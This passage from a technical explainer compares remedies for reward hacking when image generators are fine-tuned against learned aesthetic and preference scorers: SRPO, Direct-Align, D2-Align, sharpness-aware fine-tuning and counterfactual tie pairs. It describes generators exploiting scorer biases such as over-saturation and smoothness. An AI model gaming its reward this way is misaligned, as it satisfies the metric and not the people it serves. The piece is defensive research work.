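| None | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

SRPO left the HPSv2.1 score unchanged but raised the share of pictures rated excellent for realism almost fivefold. The other two methods raised the score and lowered the human ratings. Because SRPO builds on Direct-Align, most of its improvement probably comes from the relative reward. Some of the improvement may reflect the choice of words, since the training aimed at realism and the annotators then rated it.

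Direct-Align itself contributes by making it possible to train on earlier steps of image generation. Image generators of this kind start from noise and remove it step by step, settling the layout early and the texture and colour late. Previous methods trained mainly on the late steps. Direct-Align adds known noise to a finished picture, so it can recover the picture accurately even from an early step. In tests by Shen and colleagues, annotators found over-saturated, over-smooth or poorly detailed pictures more often after training on only the last quarter of the noise levels than after training on the first quarter.

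The method also depends on how often the scorer saw a word in training. "Painting", which is very common in HPSv2's training prompts, gave the best results, while the rarer "cyberpunk" produced grid-like artefacts.

An aesthetic predictor takes no prompt, so Shen and colleagues compare each picture's score with that of a slightly noisy copy. They report less reward hacking, but their only evidence is example pictures for one predictor. Why this works is less clear than it is for prompts. If a score were simply a sum of separate terms for colour, composition and noise, subtracting the two scores with equal weight would cancel the first two terms and leave the same value for every picture, so the generator would have nothing to learn from. The useful signal must therefore come from noise affecting some pictures' scores more than others'. Noise is most visible on smooth surfaces, so this version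 might reward smoothness.

For saturation, the developer can instead adjust every picture to the same colourfulness before the predictor scores it, so the generator can't gain much by adding colour. As with full invariance, the developer then has to add a separate penalty for extreme colour.

### Changing the reward's direction or flattening its surface

D2-Align keeps the reward model frozen and learns a correction in its embedding space. This correction adjusts the reward while the generator trains, with the aim of stopping varied pictures from collapsing into a single high-scoring style. Because the method learns the correction, nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand, but the correction could also lower the reward for something people like.

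A developer could instead use counterfactual pairs to estimate the direction of saturation in the embedding, by averaging the change between muted and vivid copies, and then remove that component from every picture's embedding before scoring. This removes the response to saturation but can also weaken the response to composition, which becomes b − ac under the transfer formula. For example, if the response to saturation, a, is 1.2, the response to composition, b, is 0.6, and the similarity of their directions, c, is 0.3, the response to composition falls from 0.6 to 0.24.

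Reward-sharpness-aware fine-tuning addresses a different weakness, which is that the reward can change abruptly between similar pictures. "Sharpness" here means that abruptness, not crisp edges in a picture. The method perturbs the generated pictures and the generator's weights during training, which has roughly the effect of flattening the reward surface. This should help against a pattern of pixels that adds, say, 3 points to the reward but stops working after a tiny change, because the perturbed pictures lack the bonus.

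Flattening does little to reduce a steady preference for saturation. In the lake example, lowering a picture's saturation by 0.02 lowers its score by about 0.14 points, whatever its starting saturation. Averaging the scores of nearby pictures, or using the lowest of them, leaves this slope unchanged. Tie training is better suited to these broad slopes, while flattening is better suited to narrow peaks in the score that no set of pairs is likely to include.

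### Combining the remedies with counterfactual pairs

| Remedy | What the developer must know in advance | How counterfactual pairs could help |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | the exploit, and when a prompt permits it | set the limit and test the detector |
| Correcting the generator first | no particular shortcut, but which real pictures to imitate | desensitise the preference reward used afterwards |
| SRPO with two prompts | words for the wanted and unwanted look that the scorer understands | find words that don't bring the shortcut back |
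| SRPO with a noisy copy | no particular shortcut, but a suitable amount of noise | show which biases the comparison leaves in place |
| D2-Align | no particular shortcut | supply or check the direction of the correction |
| Flattening | the size of the perturbations | remove broad slopes that flattening leaves |

Pairs made before training come from the original generator's pictures, so they become less representative as the generator changes. A developer can stop at several checkpoints, make new pairs by editing the generator's latest pictures, and measure the scorer's response again. If a preference for saturation has returned, people should rate a sample of the new pairs before the developer adds them to the training set. By then the more muted copy may be the better picture, which would make a tie label wrong.
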